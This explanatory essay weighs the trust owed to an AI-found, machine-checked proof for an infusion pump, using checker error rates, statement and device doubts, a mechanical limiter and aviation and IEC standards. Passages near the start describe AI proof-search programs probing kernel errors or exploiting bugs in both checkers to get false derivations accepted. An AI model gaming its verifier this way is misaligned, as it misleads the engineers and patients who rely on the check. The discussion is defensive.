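*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in AI-written code checked by a set of tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, code that passed the tests was more likely to contain a hidden bug. Once the researchers assigned a penalty to such code, further attempts soon brought little benefit or did more harm than good. The share of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, and much more gradually for the Code Llama models.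 Those models are now old, and a few tests are a far weaker check than a proof kernel, so the engineer can't use the paper's figures for her pump, although the reason for the effect is the same.

She should therefore ask the vendor how many attempts the program made, including abandoned runs, and which one succeeded. Acceptance on attempt 12 is better evidence than acceptance on attempt 900,000, because a program that could find a genuine proof would probably have found it earlier. She should also ask whether the program learned from its rejections. The one-in-a-billion figure is based on blind attempts, but a program that detects odd behavior in the kernel and keeps probing it has a much better chance of getting a false derivation accepted.

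Rerunning the same kernel on the same file guards against random hardware faults but otherwise barely reduces b. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes an estimate by Hales that a 77-hour calculation using 64 gigabytes of memory would have about 40 random memory errors. People have since repeated that calculation about five times and got identical results.

Some verifiers, such as AI models that act as judges, can give different verdicts on the same answer. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts can make the accepted answers less likely to be right. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 40% of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. It accepts 60% of the wrong answers three times out of four, and the rest one time in twenty. With a single verdict, 56% of the accepted answers are right. With a majority vote over very many verdicts, every wrong answer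 in the first group is accepted, and the figure drops to 50%.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one candidate repeatedly from drawing new candidates. Independent checks make the result more reliable, provided that the verifier is known to respond differently enough to true and false answers. Drawing new candidates only extends the search. Twenty approvals of the pump's formal statement by an AI judge don't establish that the judge would have rejected the clock-hour version.

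### What a second checker adds

Suppose the company runs the accepted file through a second checker, and each checker wrongly accepts one in 10,000 false derivations. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a false derivation is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁸. But if 1% of the false derivations that fool the first checker also fool the second, because the two share some code or a misunderstanding of the logic, the chance is about 0.0001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶. That is a hundred times higher than with independent errors, but still a hundred times lower than with one checker.

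| Checking | b | Odds that the pump's statement is true | Probability that the disproof is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, a million attempts | 0.001 | 9,500 to 1 | 1% |
| One checker, the original search | 0.0001 | 95,000 to 1 | 9% |
| Two checkers, 1% of errors shared | 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 million to 1 | 91% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 10⁻⁸ | 950 million to 1 | 99.9% |

The second checker matters far more for the disproof, because its agreement moves the disproof from probably wrong to probably right. Whether the two checkers share errors also matters a great deal for the disproof, so a mathematician who wants to believe it should look for a second checker written from a description of the logic, not from the first checker's code.

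Two checkers may not fail independently even if their errors are unrelated. The Lean Language Reference's notice about the July kernel error points out that one proof can exploit unrelated errors in both checkers, as the Collatz proof did. A search program that tries its proofs on both checkers can look for such a proof. It would be safer for the vendor to let the program use only Lean's kernel while it searches, then run the second checker once on the finished file. This protects only partially, because an AI model may have been trained on the second checker's code.

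The 1% is a guess, and the record is too short to support it. De Moura lists six fixes for the errors that OpenAI's search found in Lean's kernel in late July, and reports that nanoda caught all of those errors. If each fix corresponds to one error, nanoda caught six out of six. But even if nanoda shared 39% of the kernel's errors, it would have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

### Adding the doubts about the statement and the device

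Odds of 95,000 to 1 leave a doubt of about 0.00001 that the formal statement is true of the model. The engineer also has to allow for a formal statement that doesn't match the conclusion and for a pump that doesn't match the model. Suppose she has tested the statement against delivery schedules and puts the first chance at 0.01, and that after the laboratory's measurements she puts the second at 0.005. The total is

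0.00001 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.01501,

or about 1.5%. The chance that at least one of the three things is wrong can't be higher than this sum, however they are related. If they are independent, it is 1.496%.

A perfect checker would bring the total down from 1.501% to 1.5%. If having a second team write its own version of the dose limit halved the doubt about the statement, the total would fall to about 1%. The company should therefore spend its next week on the statement or the motor rather than on a third checker.

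The chain of reasons for believing a theorem is weaker than its weakest link, because the doubts about the links add up. Here the weakest link has a doubt of 1%, and the whole chain has a doubt of 1.5%. Pelc is therefore slightly too generous in writing that the chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

Experience with proof assistants supports this ranking. In an online exchange with Schmalz and Mark, Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover, but had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. This is one person's experience, mostly with proofs by people, and AI models could change the balance. But for the pump, the checker would have to be about 500 times less reliable to contribute as much doubt as the device does.

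For the famous conjecture, the checker is by far the largest source of doubt, because no device is involved and many experts know exactly what the statement should say. This is one reason mathematicians care more about a third or fourth kernel than the pump company should.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

The 1.5% is the chance that the argument for the pump's safety fails somewhere, which isn't the same as the chance that the pump is dangerous. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, connect the two. They discuss scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a report gives only the chance of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

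P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the catastrophe is a thousand times more likely than the report's figure suggests.

A proof is the extreme case because, if everything in the argument for the pump is right, the chance that the pump breaks the limit is zero, and all the remaining risk comes from the second term. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same idea to courts judging the safety of a particle collider, where most of the remaining risk is the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

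The pump may well keep to its limit even if the argument fails. Suppose that a failed argument leaves a 5% chance that the limit doesn't hold, the same as the engineer's estimate before the proof. The risk would then be 0.015 × 0.05, or 0.00075. But some failures make an overdose much more likely than 5%. If the motor delivers more than 0.01 ml per step and the code allows 1,000 steps, the pump can certainly break the limit. The risk is therefore between 0.00075 and 0.015, depending on which part of the argument is most likely to fail.

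Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. To estimate how often people make mistakes in simple calculations, they look at hospitals, where studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. They consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk assessor makes a mistake in a simple calculation. A checked derivation almost eliminates calculation errors, but it doesn't reduce errors in the theory or the model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, an error that would have remained even if every calculation had been perfect.

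"Probing the Improbable" uses retractions of scientific papers to estimate the chance that a whole argument is flawed. The raw retraction rate in a large medical database was 6.3 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

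A flaw in the report's argument could mean that the risk is much higher than one in a billion, but not much lower, because so small an estimate has almost no room to fall. If the estimate were 40%, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% chance of one in a million brings the overall risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

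The weak point is P(X | ¬A), which Ord and colleagues admit almost nobody has any idea of for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument, but they have no argument for a higher one either. Their method is a good reason not to believe a very small number in a report, but it doesn't supply the right number. The pump's engineer is better off because she can list particular failures and ask what the pump would do in each.

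Doubt about an argument never disappears, but a second, independent argument reduces it. A 2008 study gave three arguments that black holes made at the collider would be harmless, and all three would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. Physicists have several reasons to expect such black holes to decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

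### Hume on long proofs

An influential safety analysis for an earlier collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, over a million times the stated risk. With enough steps, this kind of doubt would seem to make any conclusion untrustworthy.

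In *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739), David Hume wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Viteri and DeDeo, in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), calculate that if each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a proof of more than 700 steps probably contains an error. The pump's derivation has four million lines, so even with a one-in-a-million chance of error per line, there would be less than a 2% chance that all of them were right.

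That calculation assumes that each line brings a new, independent chance of error, as it might for a person working by hand. But a kernel applies the same few rules throughout. If its code for a rule is correct, it is as correct on line 4,000,000 as on line 1. The engineer's doubt should therefore depend mainly on how many rules there are and how complicated their code is. The length of the file still matters a little, because a longer file is more likely to use a rare feature of the logic and gives hardware faults more time to occur.

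Hume noticed something similar about merchants, who rely more on how their accounts are organised than on the accountant's skill. He also saw some use in checking, since he observed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and still more when his friends approve it.

Hume's more radical argument is about doubting our own estimates of doubt. Suppose the engineer thinks she is 99% likely to be right about the dose limit. She might have misjudged that figure, so she should lower it a little. She might also have misjudged her chance of misjudging it, and so on forever. Hume concluded that if people followed reason alone, each new doubt would reduce their confidence until no belief was left. He thought people keep their beliefs only because human nature doesn't let them follow such strained reasoning very far.

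The conclusion doesn't follow, because a mistaken estimate doesn't make the dose limit false. Suppose the limit has a 99% chance of holding if her estimate is sound and a 90% chance if it isn't, and she is 99% sure the estimate is sound. Her overall probability is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 98.91%. If she doubts her judgement of the estimate too, with the same figures, she gets 98.902%. Each level of doubt has only about a tenth of the effect of the one before, so the probability never falls below 98.9%, however many levels she adds.

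In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican denies that reason requires anyone to go through all these levels. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a mistake would cost $1,000. If he has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, it is sensible to pay $50 for insurance. Going up another level would mean correcting the 95%, and for that he would need new information, such as a record of how well he has judged his own reliability before. Millican also discusses Thomas Reid's older objection that reassessing one's own reliability need not lower one's confidence. An engineer might discover, for instance, that her past estimates were too cautious.

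This reply seems decisive in the case of the pump. The engineer should ask how often checkers accept false proofs, because there is a record to consult. She might also ask how well engineers estimate such rates, but she can stop when she has no further evidence. Hume left the argument out of his later *Enquiry*.

### Steps that support each other

Viteri and DeDeo answer Hume differently. Most proofs use the same claims in several places and often reach a claim by more than one route, rather than following a single chain. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 20 steps has an 18% chance of containing a mistake. If the same 20 steps form two separate 10-step arguments for one claim, the chance that both contain a mistake is 0.9%.

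Viteri and DeDeo also allow belief to flow backwards, so a doubtful lemma becomes more believable if it leads to something everyone knows is right. They built networks of claims from 48 proofs in the proof assistant Coq and four works by human authors, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They then simulated a reader who starts mildly inclined to believe each claim and keeps adjusting that belief to fit the claims connected to it.

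With a 1% error rate per step, the simulated reader's confidence exceeded 99% for most of the theorems proved in Coq. It was 98.9% for the four-colour theorem, whose proof formed a network of 12,407 claims. If those claims formed a single chain, the chance of no mistake would be practically zero. In many of these networks, confidence rose sharply once the error rate fell below a certain level. Confidence in Wiles's proof reached only 94.1%, partly because a text for human readers doesn't mention common lemmas every time it relies on them.

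The simulated reader needs to balance reasoning forward from the axioms with reasoning back from the conclusions. If it relies too heavily on how plausible the conclusions are, any doubt about the theorem spreads back through the whole proof and can lower the reader's confidence, however good the axioms are.

Viteri and DeDeo stress that they describe how people come to believe proofs, not whether those beliefs are justified. A proof with a fatal mistake might also lead to many reasonable-looking claims and convince readers just as quickly. Testing this would require a similar collection of invalid proofs. Their result explains why mathematicians feel sure of long arguments, but it doesn't give the pump's engineer a reason to lower the 0.00001, because nobody has read her proof and the kernel's check of a line doesn't depend on how plausible the later lines look.

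Agreement among tests reduces doubt about the formal statement, because a wrong statement would have to pass every test the engineer runs. It reduces doubt much less if the tests are based on the same misunderstanding.

### Where the figures could come from

The value of s is the easiest to estimate. The vendor can run the program on a few hundred statements of similar difficulty that engineers already know to be true, and count how many it proves.

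The same approach works for b, using statements known to be false. For example, the vendor could ask for a proof that a pump with no lockout keeps to its limit, and let the program try as hard as it did on the real pump. If the checker accepts nothing in n independent runs, one can be 95% confident that b is below about 3/n. Supporting a b of 0.0001 would take 30,000 full runs, which may cost more than the pump. But 300 runs would support a b of 0.01, which still gives odds of 950 to 1 for the pump, or a doubt of about 0.001 from the checker. That is a tenth of the doubt about the formal statement. For the famous conjecture, a b of 0.01 would be useless, because the probability that the disproof is genuine would be only about 0.1%.

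We can't get b from the public lists of kernel errors, because they don't show how often a search program would run into one.

To estimate p, the company can count how many earlier pump designs passed the same tests but later broke their limits. A famous conjecture has no such record, so a figure like 0.001 mainly reflects how confident experts feel. Most experts expected Erdős's grids to be close to the best possible until an AI model found a better construction in May 2026. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the 9% to about 50%. Logical induction shows that a program can assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements in the long run, but it doesn't provide a value for p today.

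Buzzard estimated that the Lean code for about one in eight of OpenAI's October papers didn't state the paper's main theorem, so before reading anything, an engineer might put the doubt about the formal statement near 0.13. After reading the definitions and testing the limit, she can go much lower, but nobody has measured how much, so the 0.01 is a guess. The company could improve that guess by planting mistakes like the clock-hour limit in a set of formal statements and counting how many its reviewers miss.

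Measurements can replace part of the guess about the device. If the laboratory weighs the output of 600 randomly chosen pumps and finds that none delivers too much per step, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of such pumps do. This result covers only one of the listed assumptions.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says that the probabilities needed to manage risks are often imprecise and disputed, and have to come from experts' judgement. It argues that we have to use them anyway when a choice is unavoidable, since doing nothing is also a choice. The engineer should at least write down ranges instead of single figures. If the doubt about the formal statement is between 0.2% and 5%, and the doubt about the device is between 0.1% and 2%, the total is between 0.3% and 7%. Most of that range comes from the formal statement, so the exercise with planted mistakes would narrow it more than anything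 the company could do with the four-million-line file.

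## Deciding whether to act, and what to add when doubt remains

The engineer puts her doubt at about 1.5%, the sum of her doubts about the checker, the formal statement and the device. Whether she should sign the release with that much doubt depends on what happens if she is wrong and what patients gain if she is right.

Suppose the pump does 1 unit of good if the argument for its safety holds, and 1,000 units of harm if it fails. Both are totals for everyone who will ever use the pump, compared with leaving them on older pumps. The expected benefit is 0.985 × 1, or 0.985 units. The expected harm is 0.015 × 1,000, or 15 units, so she shouldn't sign. In general, with a doubt d, a benefit B and a harm H, a release does more good than harm on average only if

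d × H < (1 − d) × B,

which is the same as d < B/(B + H). For this pump the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

At the same 1.5%, she could approve other uses. Suppose a hospital wants the pump only for giving salt water to adults, where a failure would do ten times as much harm as the pump does good. The expected harm is then 0.15 units against a benefit of 0.985, so she can sign. She can also approve a bench trial, where the worst outcome is fluid spilled on the floor.

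The expected harm is 15 units only if the pump does its full harm whenever the argument fails. With the engineer's lowest estimate of the real risk, 0.00075, the expected harm is 0.75 units, which would barely justify a release. But most of her doubt is about the statement and the device, where a mistake can easily cause an overdose, so she should plan for an expected harm near 15 units.

### Adding a safeguard

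More checking may never bring the doubt down to 0.1%, but the company can also reduce the harm. Suppose it fits a mechanical limiter, a clockwork valve in the tubing. The valve measures the drug itself and closes before more than 10 ml can pass in 60 minutes. The limiter fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is any occasion on which something has to stop the flow.

Engineers usually can't multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to find how often both will fail. If two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, they will probably fail together more often than once in a million, because a demand that defeats one is likely to be hard for the other. Call a program *perfect* if it will never fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prove that engineers can multiply one program's failure rate by the chance that the other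 isn't perfect. The engineer puts that chance at 1.5% for the pump's control code. She can't use the much smaller doubt about the derivation here, because a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't make the code perfect.

On any demand there are four possibilities.

| | Code is perfect | Code is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter works | No overdose | No overdose |
| Limiter fails | No overdose | Possible overdose |

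Nobody knows how often imperfect code would fail, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the limiter does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(limiter fails and code is imperfect)
= P(limiter fails, given that code is imperfect) × P(code is imperfect)
= 0.001 × 0.015 = 0.000015.

The last line is conditional on the code being imperfect, but it still uses the limiter's ordinary failure rate, 0.001. This is valid because the code's imperfection is the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether the valve will stick this time. A failure of the code on this demand might give such information, so the same step doesn't work for two programs that both fail occasionally.

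If the code is imperfect, the limiter prevents at least 999 of every 1,000 overdoses. The harm falls from 1,000 units to 1, and the expected harm from 15 units to 0.015. On these figures the engineer can sign, although her doubt about the proof hasn't changed.

### Objections to the bound

The multiplication is valid if the engineer knows both probabilities, but she has only estimates, and the same discovery could change both estimates. If the limiter failed unexpectedly in testing, for example, she might wonder whether the company had understood the requirement. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept the bound for known probabilities in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, but object that an assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities won't be independent.

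Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for mistakes that affect both safeguards, and assuming that both then fail every time. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(limiter fails) × P(code is imperfect).

They suggest 0.00001 for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for shared faults. For the pump this gives a total of about 0.000025.

That value of C seems too low for the pump. Suppose a tenth of the 1% doubt about the formal statement concerns mistakes in the requirements document, such as a limit of 10 ml for a drug that needs 5 ml, and the limiter's designers used the same document. C is then 0.001, and the expected harm is about 1 unit, which cancels the pump's whole benefit. The company should give the limiter's designers the clinical reason for the limit and let them work out the number themselves.

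A safeguard can also share a mistake with the system it guards because of how the two are connected. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer responsible for moving the fuel could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring a property taken directly from the safety argument, which for that aircraft would be how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. A limiter for the pump should therefore measure the drug itself, because one that counted motor steps would share the assumption that each step delivers 0.01 ml.

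The bound also covers only a single demand. If the code is imperfect and the pumps meet 10,000 demands, the limiter will fail about ten times, so the chance of at least one overdose could still be close to 1.5%. The limiter makes overdoses rarer, which is enough for the calculation of expected harm but would not be enough for a reactor owner who can't accept even one accident, unless demands were very rare.

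Safeguards do harm when they act unnecessarily. On an American Airlines flight in May 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible and registered a failed data connection. The aircraft was in fact stalling and rolling that fast. The monitor's alarm triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument screens while they were trying to recover. Similarly, a limiter that closes by mistake could cut off a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up. If a mistaken stop does a hundredth as much harm as an overdose, the limiter is worth having only if it causes fewer than 100 mistaken stops for each overdose it prevents.

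Finally, the 1.5% is partly a guess. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience estimating the probability that a program is imperfect, and they use 1% in their example. They also report a rule by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which doesn't require independent beliefs. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure make the engineer 95% confident that the limiter fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and she is 90% confident that the code's probability of imperfection is at most 1.5%. She can then be at least 85% confident that the bound of 0.000015 holds.

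### What regulators accept

In civil aviation, a company can use a proof as evidence for certification, but only for some of the objectives it has to meet. The main document, DO-178C, grades software by how dangerous its failure would be, with Level A the most dangerous. Its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) accepts these three documents, all from 2011, as one way to comply with its rules (*AMC 20-115D*, 2017). A company can't use DO-333 on its own. It has to list which objectives the proof satisfies and satisfy all the others too.

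Those obligations still include testing on the actual computer, whatever a company proves about the source code. For Levels A and B, EASA also recommends that developers consider protection that works while the program is running, because static analysis (examining code without running it) may not be enough on its own. The pump has a limiter for the same reason.

A company may also have to *qualify* a tool, which means collecting evidence that the tool is dependable for its intended use. According to AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, whether a tool needs qualification usually depends on whether anyone verifies its output. By that test, the pump's proof-search program wouldn't need qualification, because a checker verifies every derivation it produces. The checker itself would need qualification unless something else verified its answer.

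DO-178C has five qualification levels for tools, and level 1 is the most demanding. EASA's guidance puts a tool that helps produce Level A software at level 1. A tool that only verifies such software is at level 4 if the company uses its results to drop or reduce other checks, and otherwise at level 5. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that developers had rarely put formal tools through this process. A related NASA project studied verifying such tools through the proof certificates they produce.

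IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Medical software has its own standard, IEC 62304, but IEC 61508 gives more detail about proofs and tools. Guidance for assessors from the 61508 Association (2023) lists formal methods as "highly recommended" for writing the software requirements at SIL 4. At every level, assessors also look for a validation plan and a recorded result for every planned test, and the people who validate the software shouldn't be the ones who developed it.

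The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition refers to a technical specification on mathematical methods, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024). The specification describes successful use of these methods as increasing confidence that software meets its SIL, but doesn't treat a proof as conclusive.

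The second edition of IEC 61508 sorts tools by the damage they can do. A compiler is in class T3, because it can put an error into the finished program. A proof checker fits class T2, because it can miss an error in the program but can't create one. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, points out that users have to qualify each new version of a tool. That rule would have been hard to follow between 22 July and 21 August 2026, when Lean had four releases with kernel fixes. A company that skipped some of them to save work would have been relying on a kernel with known errors. A small checker helps with this too, because a company can review each change to it quickly.

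In the draft third edition that EL-Sayed describes, the level a company must reach for a tool depends partly on whether users would notice the tool's mistakes. For a tool that can miss errors in the most critical software, the company must reach level 3 of 4 if nothing would reveal the tool's mistakes, but only level 1 if a check on the tool's direct input or output would. Running a second checker on the exported derivation should count as such a check, so the pump company would have a practical reason to run one.

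Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant shows how assessors can approve a system without believing that its software is perfect. Either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it was perfect would have been more believable. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the difficulty of assessing this pair. In the pump, the proved code is the part that may be perfect and the limiter is the part with a known failure rate, but the derivation holds whichever part has which role.

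Even an excellent proof doesn't let a company claim a failure rate of zero. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sets the lowest target failure rate for a single safety system at one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours for a system that works continuously. According to a note in the draft, simple systems may achieve lower rates.

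### How to spend the next week

If the pump will be in service for ten years, a week's delay loses about 1/520 of its benefit, or 0.002 units. The engineer can therefore justify another week for any work that is likely to remove more expected harm than that. The table starts from her doubts of 0.001% about the derivation, 1% about the formal statement and 0.5% about the device, and the size of each improvement is a guess.

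| Work | What it reduces | Total doubt afterwards | Expected harm, for each unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.5% | 15 |
| Run another checker | Doubt about the derivation, from 0.001% to 0.00001% | 1.5% | 15 |
| Test more pumps on the bench, including worn ones | Doubt about the device, from 0.5% to 0.2% | 1.2% | 12 |
| Reread the statement and have a second team write its own | Doubt about the statement, from 1% to 0.5% | 1% | 10 |
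| Add the limiter, with C at 0.001 | The harm when the code fails | 1.5% | 1 |
| Add the limiter and reread the statement, with C at 0.0005 | The harm, and doubt about the statement | 1% | 0.5 |
| Release the pump first for salt water in adults | The harm during the first stage | 1.5% at first | 0.15 |

None of the checks alone is enough to justify a full release. The limiter removes most of the expected harm, and almost all the rest comes from mistakes that it shares with the code. Once the company has decided to fit a limiter, the best use of the week is therefore to reread the statement against the clinical reason for the limit. The company should also run another checker, since that takes only an afternoon, but it shouldn't count this as progress on the main problem.

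A smaller syringe is a quicker safeguard than a clockwork valve, which nobody will design and test in a week. If the syringe holds 10 ml, the pump can't push out more than that before a nurse changes it, whatever the code does. Smaller syringes mean more work for the nurses and more interruptions for patients, and a 10 ml syringe doesn't help if the safe dose is really 5 ml.

Releasing in stages doesn't by itself improve the ratio of expected harm to benefit. If the company supplies 1% of the hospitals, it risks 1% of the harm for 1% of the benefit, so the expected harm is still about 15 times the benefit. The first stage makes sense if it covers patients for whom an overdose would do little harm, and if somebody measures what the pumps deliver so that the company can stop before the next stage.

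A first stage without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. EL-Sayed calculates that it takes 3 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident that software fails less than once in a million hours on average. A thousand pumps running day and night would need about four months to reach that total. Even then, the wards that give salt water to adults may never use the combination of settings that makes the pump fail with a newborn.

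### Warning signs

Any of the signs below can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a short proof isn't necessarily bad, since the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank to a small fraction of its length within days. But the engineer should hold the release until somebody finds the explanation.

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The result surprises experts | The checker has an error, or the formal statement says something other than what they think | Run a separately written checker, then ask a specialist to read the statement and its definitions |
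| The file has its own definitions of standard terms | The theorem may be about something else, such as a dose that leaves out button presses | Use the library's definitions, or ask for a proof that the two versions agree |
| The list of axioms contains an unexpected entry | The proof skips a step, relies on the compiler or assumes something about the device | Ask for a proof without it; if it describes the device, add it to the list of assumptions and measure it |
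| The proof is far shorter than expected | The assumptions contradict each other, the statement is too weak or the checker has an error | Find one ordinary run of the pump that meets all the assumptions, and test the statement on dangerous delivery schedules |
| The checker is out of date | A known error may have let the proof through | Update every checker and run them all on the saved derivation |
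| The program succeeded only after a huge number of attempts | It may have found an error in the checker instead of a proof | Run a checker that the program could not use during its search |
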